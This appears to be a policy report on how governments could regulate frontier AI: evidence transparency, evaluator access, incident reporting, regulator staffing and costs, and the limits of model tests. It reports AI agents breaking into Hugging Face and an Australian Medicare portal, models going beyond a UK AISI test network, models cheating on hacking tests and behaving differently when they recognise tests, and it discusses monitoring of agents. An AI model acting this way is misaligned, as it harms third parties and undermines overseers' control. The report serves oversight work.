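Giving officials a confidential copy would let a few government experts see the evidence, which would help the government more than it would help safety research. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report test results, but training may simply have taught their models to do well on those tests. She thinks researchers can't develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on experts whose reasoning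 is hidden.

One compromise would be to publish the redacted evidence later. A training method that is valuable now may be common knowledge within a year, so a redaction could expire after a year unless the company showed that it was still needed. Outsiders could then check old judgements, and evaluators would know that their work would eventually face scrutiny.

### Access that a foreign government can interrupt

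In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked for the latest models to be withheld from UK AISI. UK AISI was testing the latest models again by October, but the request had shown that nearly three years of good work gives little protection to a body with no legal right to access.

If Anthropic and OpenAI together keep introducing a notable model about every three weeks, a regulator that lost access for just six weeks would miss the chance to test two of them before release.

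A legal power would improve Britain's position but not make it secure. If a company needed British approval to sell its model in Britain, it would have to choose between following the White House's wishes and selling to British customers. It might delay its British release. Officials would then have time to test the model before the British public could use it, but they would lose the early warning, which customers in other countries might also need. The EU could face the same difficulty, despite its stronger powers.

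### Two incidents, from event to official knowledge

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's engineers first saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026, and an audit explained it about two months later, in July. The company then announced the break-in. European officials sent their first formal requests about laboratory security in late August, roughly three to four months after the engineers first saw the traffic.

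Most of the delay before July arose inside OpenAI. According to Kwon and Casper, the code of practice already covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving models that a developer has never released. But in May OpenAI didn't know it had a breach to report. An outsider reading the same logs might have recognised the problem sooner, though the engineers who built the systems did not.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". It is unclear when OpenAI noticed the breach. A 72-hour reporting rule would have removed most of the delay if OpenAI knew in June, but very little if it only found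 out in September.

The Australian government owned the computers involved but still had to wait to hear from an American company. This is a reason to require developers to notify foreign victims as well as their home regulator. A regulator could also collect reports from organisations that AI agents break into, since some of them may notice before the developer does.

Public testers can also be slow to report problems. On 25 July, UK AISI began a hacking test of several models in a simulated network, and some of the models went beyond its boundaries. According to OpenAI, security monitoring detected unusual activity on 28 July, and UK AISI contained it within about an hour. UK AISI identified 19 events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. It told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the activity was detected, and OpenAI published an account the next day.

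UK AISI took three days to notice the incident and an hour to respond, which compares well with the summer's other incidents. A likely reason is that it was monitoring a test it had set up itself, so it knew which activity was out of place. But it took twice as long to inform OpenAI as New York's law gives developers to inform the state. The incident also shows that a regulator that tests models with lowered safeguards needs good containment and must report its own accidents.

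### Reporting duties and whistleblowers

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. Both require a report within 24 hours if people are at imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines prevent a company from waiting until it has finished its investigation or prepared a public statement. The company can first report briefly what happened and what it doesn't yet know, then send a fuller report later.

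The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. If a law counts only events that hurt somebody, a company need not report an agent that escapes from a test and does no damage. Regulators would learn most from such cases, since they reveal a weakness before it causes a disaster. But if every odd result counts, regulators will receive thousands of reports and may overlook the important ones. Regulators could ask for a full report on any unauthorised access to a third party's systems, and a monthly list of smaller failures.

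Incident reports also leave out normal operations. Kwon and Casper point out that officials may hear about an accident without having seen what led up to it. They would have no baseline for judging whether an agent's behaviour was unusual. A regulator would have that baseline if it read logs regularly, as Bennett's supervisors would.

Employees can reveal what a company has noticed and chosen not to report. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for concerns and to give monthly updates on their response to each one. Its whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who saw something strange in a log might not qualify. The RAISE Act had no equivalent protection when Kwon and Casper compared the two.

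Whistleblowing depends on somebody recognising the problem and risking their career to report it. It might have helped if an OpenAI employee had known about the Medicare breach in June, but it would not have helped with the Hugging Face traffic in May because nobody at the company had understood what it was.

Embedded evaluators could make it easier for employees to raise doubts, since talking to an evaluator takes less courage than complaining to a government. OpenAI's terms discourage this. According to Boise State Public Radio, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring the company in before any substantive discussion. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved. That helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask for, but does little for an employee who is nervous about raising a concern. METR had proposed private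 interviews with staff, and a regulator should insist on them.

### How to find out whether access is enough

Several teams could assess the same model with different levels of access. The first would use public documents and an ordinary user account, the second would also have a version of the model without safeguards and the company's test results, and the third would have all of that plus logs and interviews. If their conclusions agreed, a regulator could manage with light access. METR's autumn work at Anthropic suggests the conclusions would differ, but it involved only one company and one evaluator. Transluce's promised list of refused requests will show how often a developer withholds something an evaluator thinks it needs.

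To measure notice delay, a regulator should record when each incident happened, when the company first saw a sign of it, when it understood the sign, and when it told the authorities. A few dozen records would show which step takes longest. If companies usually understand an incident quickly but report it late, stricter deadlines and larger fines should solve most of the problem. If they take months to understand what their own logs contain, officials will have to get better at reading those logs.

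A lawsuit may provide some of this evidence sooner. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI may well dispute the number and the description. But if the case produces a dated list of the incidents, anyone will be able to count how many a public authority knew about before the state began to investigate.

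## Whether a regulator can get the people, money and computing power

A regulator with access to all of a developer's logs would learn nothing from them if it had no staff able to interpret them. Governments have so far assigned few people with this skill to work on frontier models, and the body with the strongest legal powers is especially short of them.

### What the three bodies have now

When the European Commission set up its AI Office in May 2024, it planned to employ more than 140 people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*. The Office had about 145 staff when its enforcement powers began in August 2026, and 36 of them worked in the unit that evaluates the most capable models, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission gave a slightly higher figure in June, when it told the European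 Parliament that its AI safety unit had over 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on*.

The EU unit has about 35 staff and needs more than 150, according to the AI researcher Théophile Touzet, cited in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. Lawfare reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 by 2030. Both targets are more than four times the unit's present size.

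Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Even if all of them joined the evaluation unit, it would have about 74 people, half of what Touzet thinks it needs. The Office's workload is growing too. The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus makes the Office responsible for AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the Office would also cover any system whose maker built the underlying model. That would presumably include ChatGPT. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that the Commission wanted 53 more people, partly to handle these duties.

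A regulator with so few people can't work on one danger without neglecting another. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Dagens PS that the Commission must not spend all its supervisory resources on hacking and loss of control just because those risks make headlines.

Britain has more people but fewer powers. Its AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion. The institute's parent department, DSIT (2026), says it has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. That averages about one a month since November 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI together have been introducing notable models faster than that, so the institute would have to test models faster than it has on average to keep up with those two companies alone.

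The American centre, CAISI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget according to ABC News. It has also lost staff and has no permanent head. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models it tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

### Pay and hiring

In autumn 2025 the AI Office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. Technical workers at the leading AI companies can easily earn packages worth more than $1 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said the salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" in this one.

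Britain's AI Security Institute pays better. Its *Expression of Interest*, a job notice, lists salaries from £65,000 to £145,000, outside the usual government pay framework for digital jobs. The top salary combines £74,605 in ordinary civil service pay with a £70,395 technical allowance. At $1.35 to the pound, the rate Transformer used, it is about $196,000, less than a fifth of what a good engineer might earn at an AI laboratory.

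Yet by August 2025, less than two years after it opened, the institute had about 250 employees, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It can attract some of the companies' staff without matching their pay. Many people will give up a lot of money for interesting work they think matters, particularly if they can start soon.

The AI Office makes recruitment harder than it needs to be. Transformer reports that its hiring takes several months, and candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The office can employ only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance nationalities, while the British institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. At least two people left the AI Office for the British institute in 2025.

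Two senior posts took a long time to fill. The evaluation unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse to the job, an experienced official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still vacant the following autumn. Verdict reports that by August 2026 it had gone to Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist.

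The Office had just over 125 staff in September 2025 and hoped to add 35 by the end of the year. Eleven months later it had added about 20. At that rate, the evaluation unit would take about five years to grow from 36 people to 150, even if every recruit to the Office joined it. The British institute's growth suggests that the Office's slow growth is due more to European hiring rules than to a worldwide shortage of experts. But a shortage would become more likely if several governments tried to hire as fast as the British institute.

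### What supervision would cost

The Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the largest American banks. If Bennett is right that three to six American companies are at the frontier, the same staffing would take 45 to 120 supervisors. The table shows their cost at several levels of pay.

| Yearly cost per person | 45 supervisors | 120 supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| $120,000, the top salary the EU AI Office advertised | $5.4 million | $14.4 million |
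| $196,000, the top salary at the UK institute | $8.8 million | $23.5 million |
| $356,000, the UK institute's whole budget divided by its 250 staff | $16 million | $43 million |
| $1 million, the lower end of seven-figure laboratory pay | $45 million | $120 million |

The $356,000 row is the most realistic for a public agency because it includes costs beyond salaries, such as managers, offices, pensions and the institute's other spending. It probably leaves out some of the value of the public computers the institute uses.

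Testing also needs computing power. One of the few published prices is for the British institute's hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. A typical attempt by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and used $168 of computing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute ran the test 12 times, which would cost about $2,000 at that price.

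A regulator that ran 100 tests as long as this one, 12 times each, would spend about $200,000 per model. Anthropic and OpenAI each introduced four or five notable models in half a year. If every company introduced models at that rate, about nine a year, testing would cost about $5 million a year for three companies and $11 million for six. Adding the staff costs from the third row brings the total to roughly $21 million to $54 million.

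In June 2026, seven weeks before they introduced the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan published a draft bill that would have authorised $100 million a year for the American centre from 2027 to 2029. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* lists the centre's tasks as evaluating AI systems, monitoring progress and writing voluntary standards. The draft didn't include supervising companies, but $100 million would be enough for that too, with a good deal left over. The current $10 million would pay for about 28 people at the British average, fewer than two of the Federal Reserve's teams, and leave nothing for testing.

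Two of the assumptions could easily be wrong. If the regulator had to pay laboratory wages, 120 supervisors alone would cost more than the draft's whole budget. Computing could also cost far more. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the British institute has warned that cheap tests make models look less capable than they are, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". With ten times as much computing per test, the bill for six companies would be about $109 million, more than twice the cost of the staff. A law could make developers supply the computing for tests of their own models. The public would then not have to pay for it, and it would be a small part of the cost of building a model.

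Skilled labour may be scarcer than money or computing power. The institute spent five months building one test, Zero Energy. At that pace, a single team would need more than 40 years to build 100 tests of the same difficulty, so most of a regulator's tests would be simpler or come from somebody else.

### Fees, allowances and borrowed experts

The obvious way to pay for the regulator is to charge the developers. The $54 million estimate, divided equally among six companies, comes to $9 million each. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research would hardly notice, but $9 million is nearly 2% of revenue for one that earns $500 million, the lower limit in Anthropic's framework. A fee proportional to revenue would be fairer to smaller companies. The fee should also not depend on the number of reviews, or companies would suspect the regulator of ordering extra ones to raise money.

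Once a legislature had agreed to fees on AI companies, the agency would not have to fight for its budget every year. But the money would come from very few companies. If one of six equal contributors merged with a rival or left the market, the agency would lose a sixth of its income and still have the same salaries to pay. It would need a reserve, or a law that spread the loss over the remaining companies. Fees also would not help it recruit experts if civil service rules still limited what it could pay.

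Special pay scales address that problem directly and are cheap. The British allowances range from about £25,000 to £70,000, so paying them to 100 technical staff costs between £2.5 million and £7 million a year, or 4% to 11% of the institute's budget. The political difficulty is probably greater, because an engineer on the top allowance earns almost twice as much as a colleague of the same civil service rank. Hiring foreigners costs even less, although some jobs require security clearance that not every applicant can get.

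Secondments let a regulator borrow people it could not recruit permanently. The British institute accepts them, and DSIT also brings in outsiders through an exchange programme. A university researcher may be glad to spend a year testing unreleased models, and the university may keep paying part of the salary. But the researcher then leaves, taking most of what they learned about a company's systems. The best-qualified candidates often work for the developers, which would expect to get back any staff they lent to the regulator.

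The EU has also appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. According to Lawfare, the AI Office can appoint panel members to carry out evaluations, and the panel can trigger an evaluation by sending the Office a formal alert about a large-scale risk. The panel gives the Office access to people who would never move to Brussels. But if each expert could spare 20 days a year, it would provide only 1,200 working days, about as many as five or six full-time staff. Experts with other jobs are also hard to summon at short notice, which matters if an AI agent has just broken out of a test.

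Public bodies can also lend staff to one another. The EU's cybersecurity agency supports the Commission, and Anthropic has offered that agency access to its Mythos model. Lending staff is sensible for hacking, where governments already employ many experts, but few agencies have anyone who knows how to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers.

A regulator that can't get enough people, money and computing power will rely on the companies for its expertise. Dickinson cites Gary Marchant, who described the pacing problem, as saying that agencies lack the expertise and resources to regulate emerging technologies comprehensively and so turn to industry experts. The sceptics' criticism is reasonable for the AI Office and CAISI as they are now, but the British institute shows that a government can do better when it tries.

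### How much of the work AI could do

AI might do some of the work of regulating it. Software already runs most tests. It gives the model a task, lets it use tools, and marks the result, often with no person involved. The British institute lets anyone use its testing program, Inspect, so a new regulator wouldn't have to write its own.

Zero Energy shows that running tests is now quick and cheap, but people still have to think of harder ones. The test took five months of human work, and the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed even once. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so the test was too easy the first time this model took it.

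A regulator could also use AI to read documents and logs. A model could compare every claim in a developer's risk report with the test results behind it and list the contradictions for an official to check. It could search months of logs for agents that tried to get into systems they had no reason to access. A team of 20 could not read all of those logs, so a model would help a great deal even if it made some mistakes.

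So far, the time AI tools save in government looks modest. In a staff survey, 57% of DSIT's employees said the tools saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 27% across the civil service. If 57% of the staff at a 120-person agency each saved an hour, the agency would gain 68 hours a week, equivalent to about two extra employees. That is a minimum, and it comes mostly from general office tools. Software built for examining AI developers might save much more.

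Governments may be slow to build the capacity to use AI. *AI and the public administration* (2026), a report by the French government inspectorate IGAS, found that public bodies each develop their own tools for jobs such as summarising and translation, within their own budgets and skills, and share little. In October 2026 a group of advisers urged the European Commission to try out AI in two or three volunteer departments by the end of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026). At the current rate measured by METR, the length of task that models can complete would grow about fifteenfold in the 14 months to that deadline.

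A regulator would also have to choose its AI carefully. It could hardly send one developer's secrets to a competitor's model, or rely on a company's own model to find flaws in that company's safety report. Running an open-weight model on government computers would keep the secrets within government, but the model would be somewhat weaker than the ones under review.

### Whether AI can judge safety work

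Much of a regulator's work involves judgements that a computer can't mark as right or wrong, such as whether a company's safety plan is convincing or which of two dangers deserves a closer look. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a similar kind of judgement by asking AI models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For the test, they kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one at least two points above the other. Researchers outside that person's discussion favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time.

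The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The other models did about as well as guessing. With only 92 pairs, each model's result could be off by about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. The gap between the best model and the researchers is still fairly clear.

Some of the errors would be worrying in an AI assisting a regulator. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated confidence in one of them by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. An AI reviewer that did this might approve a safety report just because it answered every item on the form.

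There are reasons not to read too much into the result. Before the discussions and the filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely more than chance, so the answers counted as right are opinions that remained after a selection process. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that both the researchers and the models had too little to work with, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models could not search the web. Fable 5 did do better with more effort, scoring 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

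Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both came out after Fable 5 and are among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Evidently, a model can be very good at tasks with a clear goal and still lack the judgement of an experienced safety researcher.

For now, AI could help a regulator run more tests and read more documents with the same staff, but it could not replace the senior people who decide what to test and whether to trust the results. Governments also find these people the hardest to hire. The staffing estimate of 45 to 120 might fall as the tools improve, most likely because fewer people would be needed to review routine reports.

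### Finding out what a regulator needs

If the AI Office and the British institute published how long each hire took, how many candidates withdrew and the reasons they gave, governments could see much more clearly whether low pay, slow procedures or citizenship rules hindered recruitment most. The AI Office could also test the effect of pay by offering British-style allowances in one unit for two years. If that unit's vacancies stayed open, low pay was not the main problem there.

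Estimates of how many people the work requires are still mostly expert guesses. The New York Fed's records of hours worked showed how many people it used for each bank. An AI regulator could likewise record the hours and computing costs of each review, and list the checks it skipped for lack of staff. After a year, it could say what ten more evaluators would let it do.

A regulator could test AI reviewers by giving them safety reports with known flaws and having officials who had not seen the reports review them separately. Criticisms of the reports would have to be unpublished, so that no model could have been trained on them. If the models found most of the flaws with few false alarms, a small agency could safely use them for the first reading of safety reports. If they missed flaws that experienced officials caught, the agency would need to hire more officials.

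## Whether the tests tell a regulator what it needs to know

A regulator with early access, enough time and a full staff could still misjudge a model if its tests measured the wrong thing. Unlike car crash-testers, who know what they are measuring and can repeat the same test on next year's car, AI evaluators have to work out what each result means and replace their tests every few months.

### What a pass or a failure means

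A capability test gives a model a task, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and checks whether it succeeds. Success is fairly solid evidence that the model can do that kind of task, provided it didn't cheat. Evaluators have to check for cheating. The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found it in all its tests of hacking ability.

A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have worded the task badly, given the model poor tools or stopped it too early. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) states the general rule that evaluations can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one.

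A model's test results depend on the tools and computing power it is given. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* says that better software for connecting a model to its tools consistently raised scores on the institute's hacking tests. The institute later found that letting models use more computing power changed their measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast the frontier seemed to move. Two agencies could therefore test the same model and disagree about how dangerous it is because one had a larger budget. A sensible evaluator would keep adding computing power until the score stopped improving. If the money ran out first, the evaluator should report the score as a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

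When evaluators test how a model behaves, rather than what it can do, good results are less reliable than bad ones. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 uses. An evaluator who tries it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, yet a million uses after release would produce about 100 dangerous events. After 1,000 clean attempts, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean attempts, all of which would have to resemble the ways people really use the model.

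A model's performance also varies widely between tasks that sound alike. OpenAI reports that its research agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. A regulator that tested only one of these would get a poor idea of how much AI research the agents could take over.

### Best performance and reliable performance

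Most tests measure how well a model does on hard problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how consistently models answer easy ones, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers started with questions that most people could answer without special knowledge but that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. They then grouped close variants in fours, for a total of 544 questions.

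The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants. Much of the drop comes from requiring several correct answers in a row, since a model that is right 97% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of one another, will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. Questions about pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the model think for longer helped much less with these than with text.

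These figures show why a regulator needs two different measurements. To judge whether a model could help an attacker, the regulator should look at the model's best performance, since an attacker can throw away the failures. But it needs to know how often an agent goes wrong before it can judge whether that agent can safely run part of a power grid. The figures don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues looked for questions that models handle poorly.

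Safeguards, like a power grid, need to be judged by their rare failures as well as their average performance. If a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests, someone who makes 100 different attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it, assuming each attempt has an independent 1% chance. An agency that published only a single average score would hide this risk.

### How quickly tests wear out

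In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of its mathematics benchmark. The best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models. If a legislature had named Tier 4 in a bill the day it appeared, the test might well have been useless before the bill became law.

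Tests of everyday competence also become outdated. Kelly (2026) reports in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* that models improved markedly on the exam within six months.

Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, evaluators know that it can do at least that much but not how much more. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR could only place between 5 and 66 hours. That range runs from most of a working day for a skilled person to more than a working week.

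In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities models need for AI research are becoming harder to measure. One main reason is that harder tasks take people longer, and METR needs people's times to judge how hard a task is. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists do each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, not including the cost of designing the tasks.

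The other reason is that models are weakest at work that a computer can't grade. When METR asked models to design new tests, human experts had to grade the results. Newsroom America reports that newer models, such as Opus 5.5, moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. That is useful to know, but nobody can extrapolate from it to predict when a model will be good at the job. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

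Replacing a test also makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. When METR updated its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the time horizon's doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Over a year, the old figure implies roughly tenfold growth and the new one seventeenfold. METR considers the new tasks better overall but thinks they probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A regulator could reduce this problem by running both the old and new tests on several models before dropping the old ones.

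Scores are also a poor guide to how much more capable one model is than another. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally*, argues that benchmarks can usually rank models but can't measure how far apart they are, because a small rise in score could mean a large gain in ability or hardly any. Lawmakers should therefore be wary of a rule that requires a new review whenever a score rises by a set amount, such as ten points.

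A saturated test can still be useful. If every new model can break into the simulated network, officials can assume the next one can too. They can stop looking for reassurance in what it can't do and spend their time on its safeguards and on who can use it. Saturated tests are less useful when a regulator wants to know how fast models are improving, or how close they are to a danger that nobody has built a good test for.

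### Strong evidence about old models

Biological weapons are a danger of that kind. Frontier models already outperform experts on some written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, but these tests don't measure the manual skill that laboratory work requires. They also don't show whether a beginner would know what to ask the model or could use the answer.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, randomly assigned to have help from AI models available in mid-2025 or to work without it. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group, so they couldn't choose whichever method gave the most striking result. Independent judges decided whether participants had succeeded.

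AI made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks. This is much better evidence than a written test score, and it counts against the assumption that a model that outscores experts on such tests will turn a beginner into a competent biologist.

The trial's result doesn't show that AI gave no help. With 153 people, only a large effect would be distinguishable from chance. If one novice in ten would have succeeded without AI, for example, AI would have had to more than double that rate for a trial of this size to rule out chance with much confidence. Hong and colleagues describe their trial as the largest public one of its kind, so regulators can't turn to a bigger public one.

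The trial also came out in February 2026, when the models it tested were more than half a year old. OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 and had reached GPT-6.2 by late 2026. A regulator that required a trial like this for every model would always be judging models that developers had since replaced. If it relied on written tests instead, its results would be current, but it would be unclear what they meant.

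A regulator with a permanent laboratory could keep the staff, equipment and procedures ready and repeat the trial every year with the newest models. It could also give the same models the usual written tests. After a few rounds, officials would know whether higher scores on the written tests went with more success in the laboratory, and could use that to interpret the written scores of new models.

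### The limits of expert understanding

The problems so far concern collecting enough good evidence, but Rost thinks that at some point more evidence will stop helping because officials will not be able to understand it. He compares six existing arrangements for overseeing technology, from oversight of the software that American courts use to predict reoffending to AI companies' voluntary commitments.

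The court software uses ordinary statistics, and only trade secrecy prevents the public from inspecting it. If a court ordered the company to disclose the method, any competent statistician could check it. Disclosure only partly helps the FDA, whose reviewers can understand each AI medical device but can't keep watch over all of the more than 1,250 they have authorised. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium, but nobody has a comparable way to measure what an AI model can do.

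Rost argues that disclosure may fail altogether with frontier models. Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so an evaluator with every training log might still not know what a model will do in ordinary use. Most remedies for information asymmetry assume that officials would understand the facts if the company handed them over. Rost expects this assumption to become less true as models improve, because officials' own abilities will stay about the same.

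His comparison is thin evidence for a trend. Rost made all the ratings himself, and he says that six cases can't show whether oversight suffers because the models are so capable or because the institutions are weak. Most of the pattern disappears without the companies' voluntary commitments. The logic of his argument doesn't depend on the ratings, though.

He probably overstates how often an examiner must be as capable as the system being tested. An official who couldn't break into a company's network can still see whether a model did. Many dangerous abilities have a visible result, and checking it takes far less skill than producing it. His argument is more convincing for work without a visible result, such as a new biological design or a long plan for making the next model safe.

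Experts already make mistakes when they write very hard tests. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of expert-level questions, and found that 16 of the official answers were wrong or physically impossible. A model that got all 99 right would score about 84% against that answer key, and an evaluator might mistake the lost marks for weakness in physics. All 99 questions needed several steps of reasoning, so the rest of the exam may have fewer errors.

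Rost also points out that a regulator can order a company to shut a system down without knowing how it works inside. For this reason he rates the FDA, which can recall products, as strong at correcting problems, and UK AISI, which can't compel anybody, as failing. The power to stop a model becomes more valuable as expert judgement becomes less reliable. But officials still need some ground for using it, and when they understand little, they will halt harmless models as well as miss dangerous ones. A legislature can at least decide in advance which of these mistakes it would rather officials make.

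### Examining the company instead

If a regulator can't be sure what a model will do, it can ask whether the company would notice a problem and respond to it. Bennett's bank-style supervisors would usually begin this way, and private evaluators have started to combine the approach with ordinary testing. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist". OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). But the answers came from the company, so a regulator would want to see the records behind them.

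The Hugging Face break-in shows what such an examination could achieve. In April 2026, an examiner could have asked OpenAI for the last 20 security alerts from its test systems and how long staff had taken to explain each one. If some had gone unexplained for weeks, the examiner could have demanded faster checks before engineers saw the strange traffic in May and failed to understand it. No examiner could have predicted that OpenAI's agents would attack Hugging Face, but the request doesn't depend on such predictions, so it will also make sense for next year's models, whatever they can do.

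Such an examination depends heavily on access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that redactions mostly prevent outsiders from judging how convincing METR's data from its autumn work at Anthropic was.

A company can also have excellent procedures and still rely on a bad test. Suppose its safety plan allows a release whenever a model fails a biology test. The company runs the test carefully, records everything and follows the result, but the test doesn't measure the ability that matters. An examiner who looked only at procedure would approve the release. Process review is therefore useful alongside model testing but a poor replacement for it. A regulator should rely on it most where tests are weakest, as with loss of control, and less where a test gives a clear result, as with hacking.

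### Secret tests, monitoring and technical guidance

Keeping tests secret and renewing them often, as Hassabis proposes, would partly solve the problem of tests ageing. Kelly and colleagues have published only about a fifth of the questions in Humanity's First Exam, and Google is running a public competition to help keep the exam current.

Secrecy makes errors harder to find, though. Outsiders discovered the wrong physics answers because they could read the questions. A regulator could get much of the benefit of both secrecy and openness by letting a few independent scientists check its secret tests and by publishing each test after retiring it. Replacing the questions also doesn't help much with rare behaviour, since a new set of 1,000 questions is no more likely than the old one to catch something that happens once in 10,000 uses.

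Monitoring a model in use helps with rare behaviour because the number of uses is so large. UK AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 2 December 2026, describes how people or software can examine an AI system's actions and outputs to detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. A monitor can then trigger an automatic safeguard or request human review. An agent that misbehaves once in 10,000 uses would misbehave about 100 times in a million, often enough for engineers to look for a cause.

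UK AISI is cautious about how well monitoring works. Many monitoring techniques are new, their limits are poorly understood, and some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops. Monitoring also comes too late to prevent the first failure, which matters far more if an agent helps somebody make a virus than if it deletes a file. A developer also can't monitor an open-weight model that somebody has downloaded and runs on their own computer. Monitoring suits companies' internal models particularly well, because the company controls the computers and the agents may be doing its most sensitive work.

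In October 2026, UK AISI brought several of these ideas closer to practice with its guidance for frontier developers, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. The paper warns that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems, especially as risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building a model. It draws on three years of testing to set out the technical practices and controls that UK AISI considers most urgent, and invites companies to help develop them.

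The institute does not want to make these practices compulsory, though it hopes they could later inform formal technical standards. Companies can ignore this guidance, but it could give a regulator with legal powers, such as the EU AI Office, a starting point for deciding what to ask companies about. The practices may need frequent revision because the science is unfinished. In July 2026, Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still listed the evaluation of AI systems, and secure facilities for doing it, among the subjects that need more research.

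### What would show that the tests work

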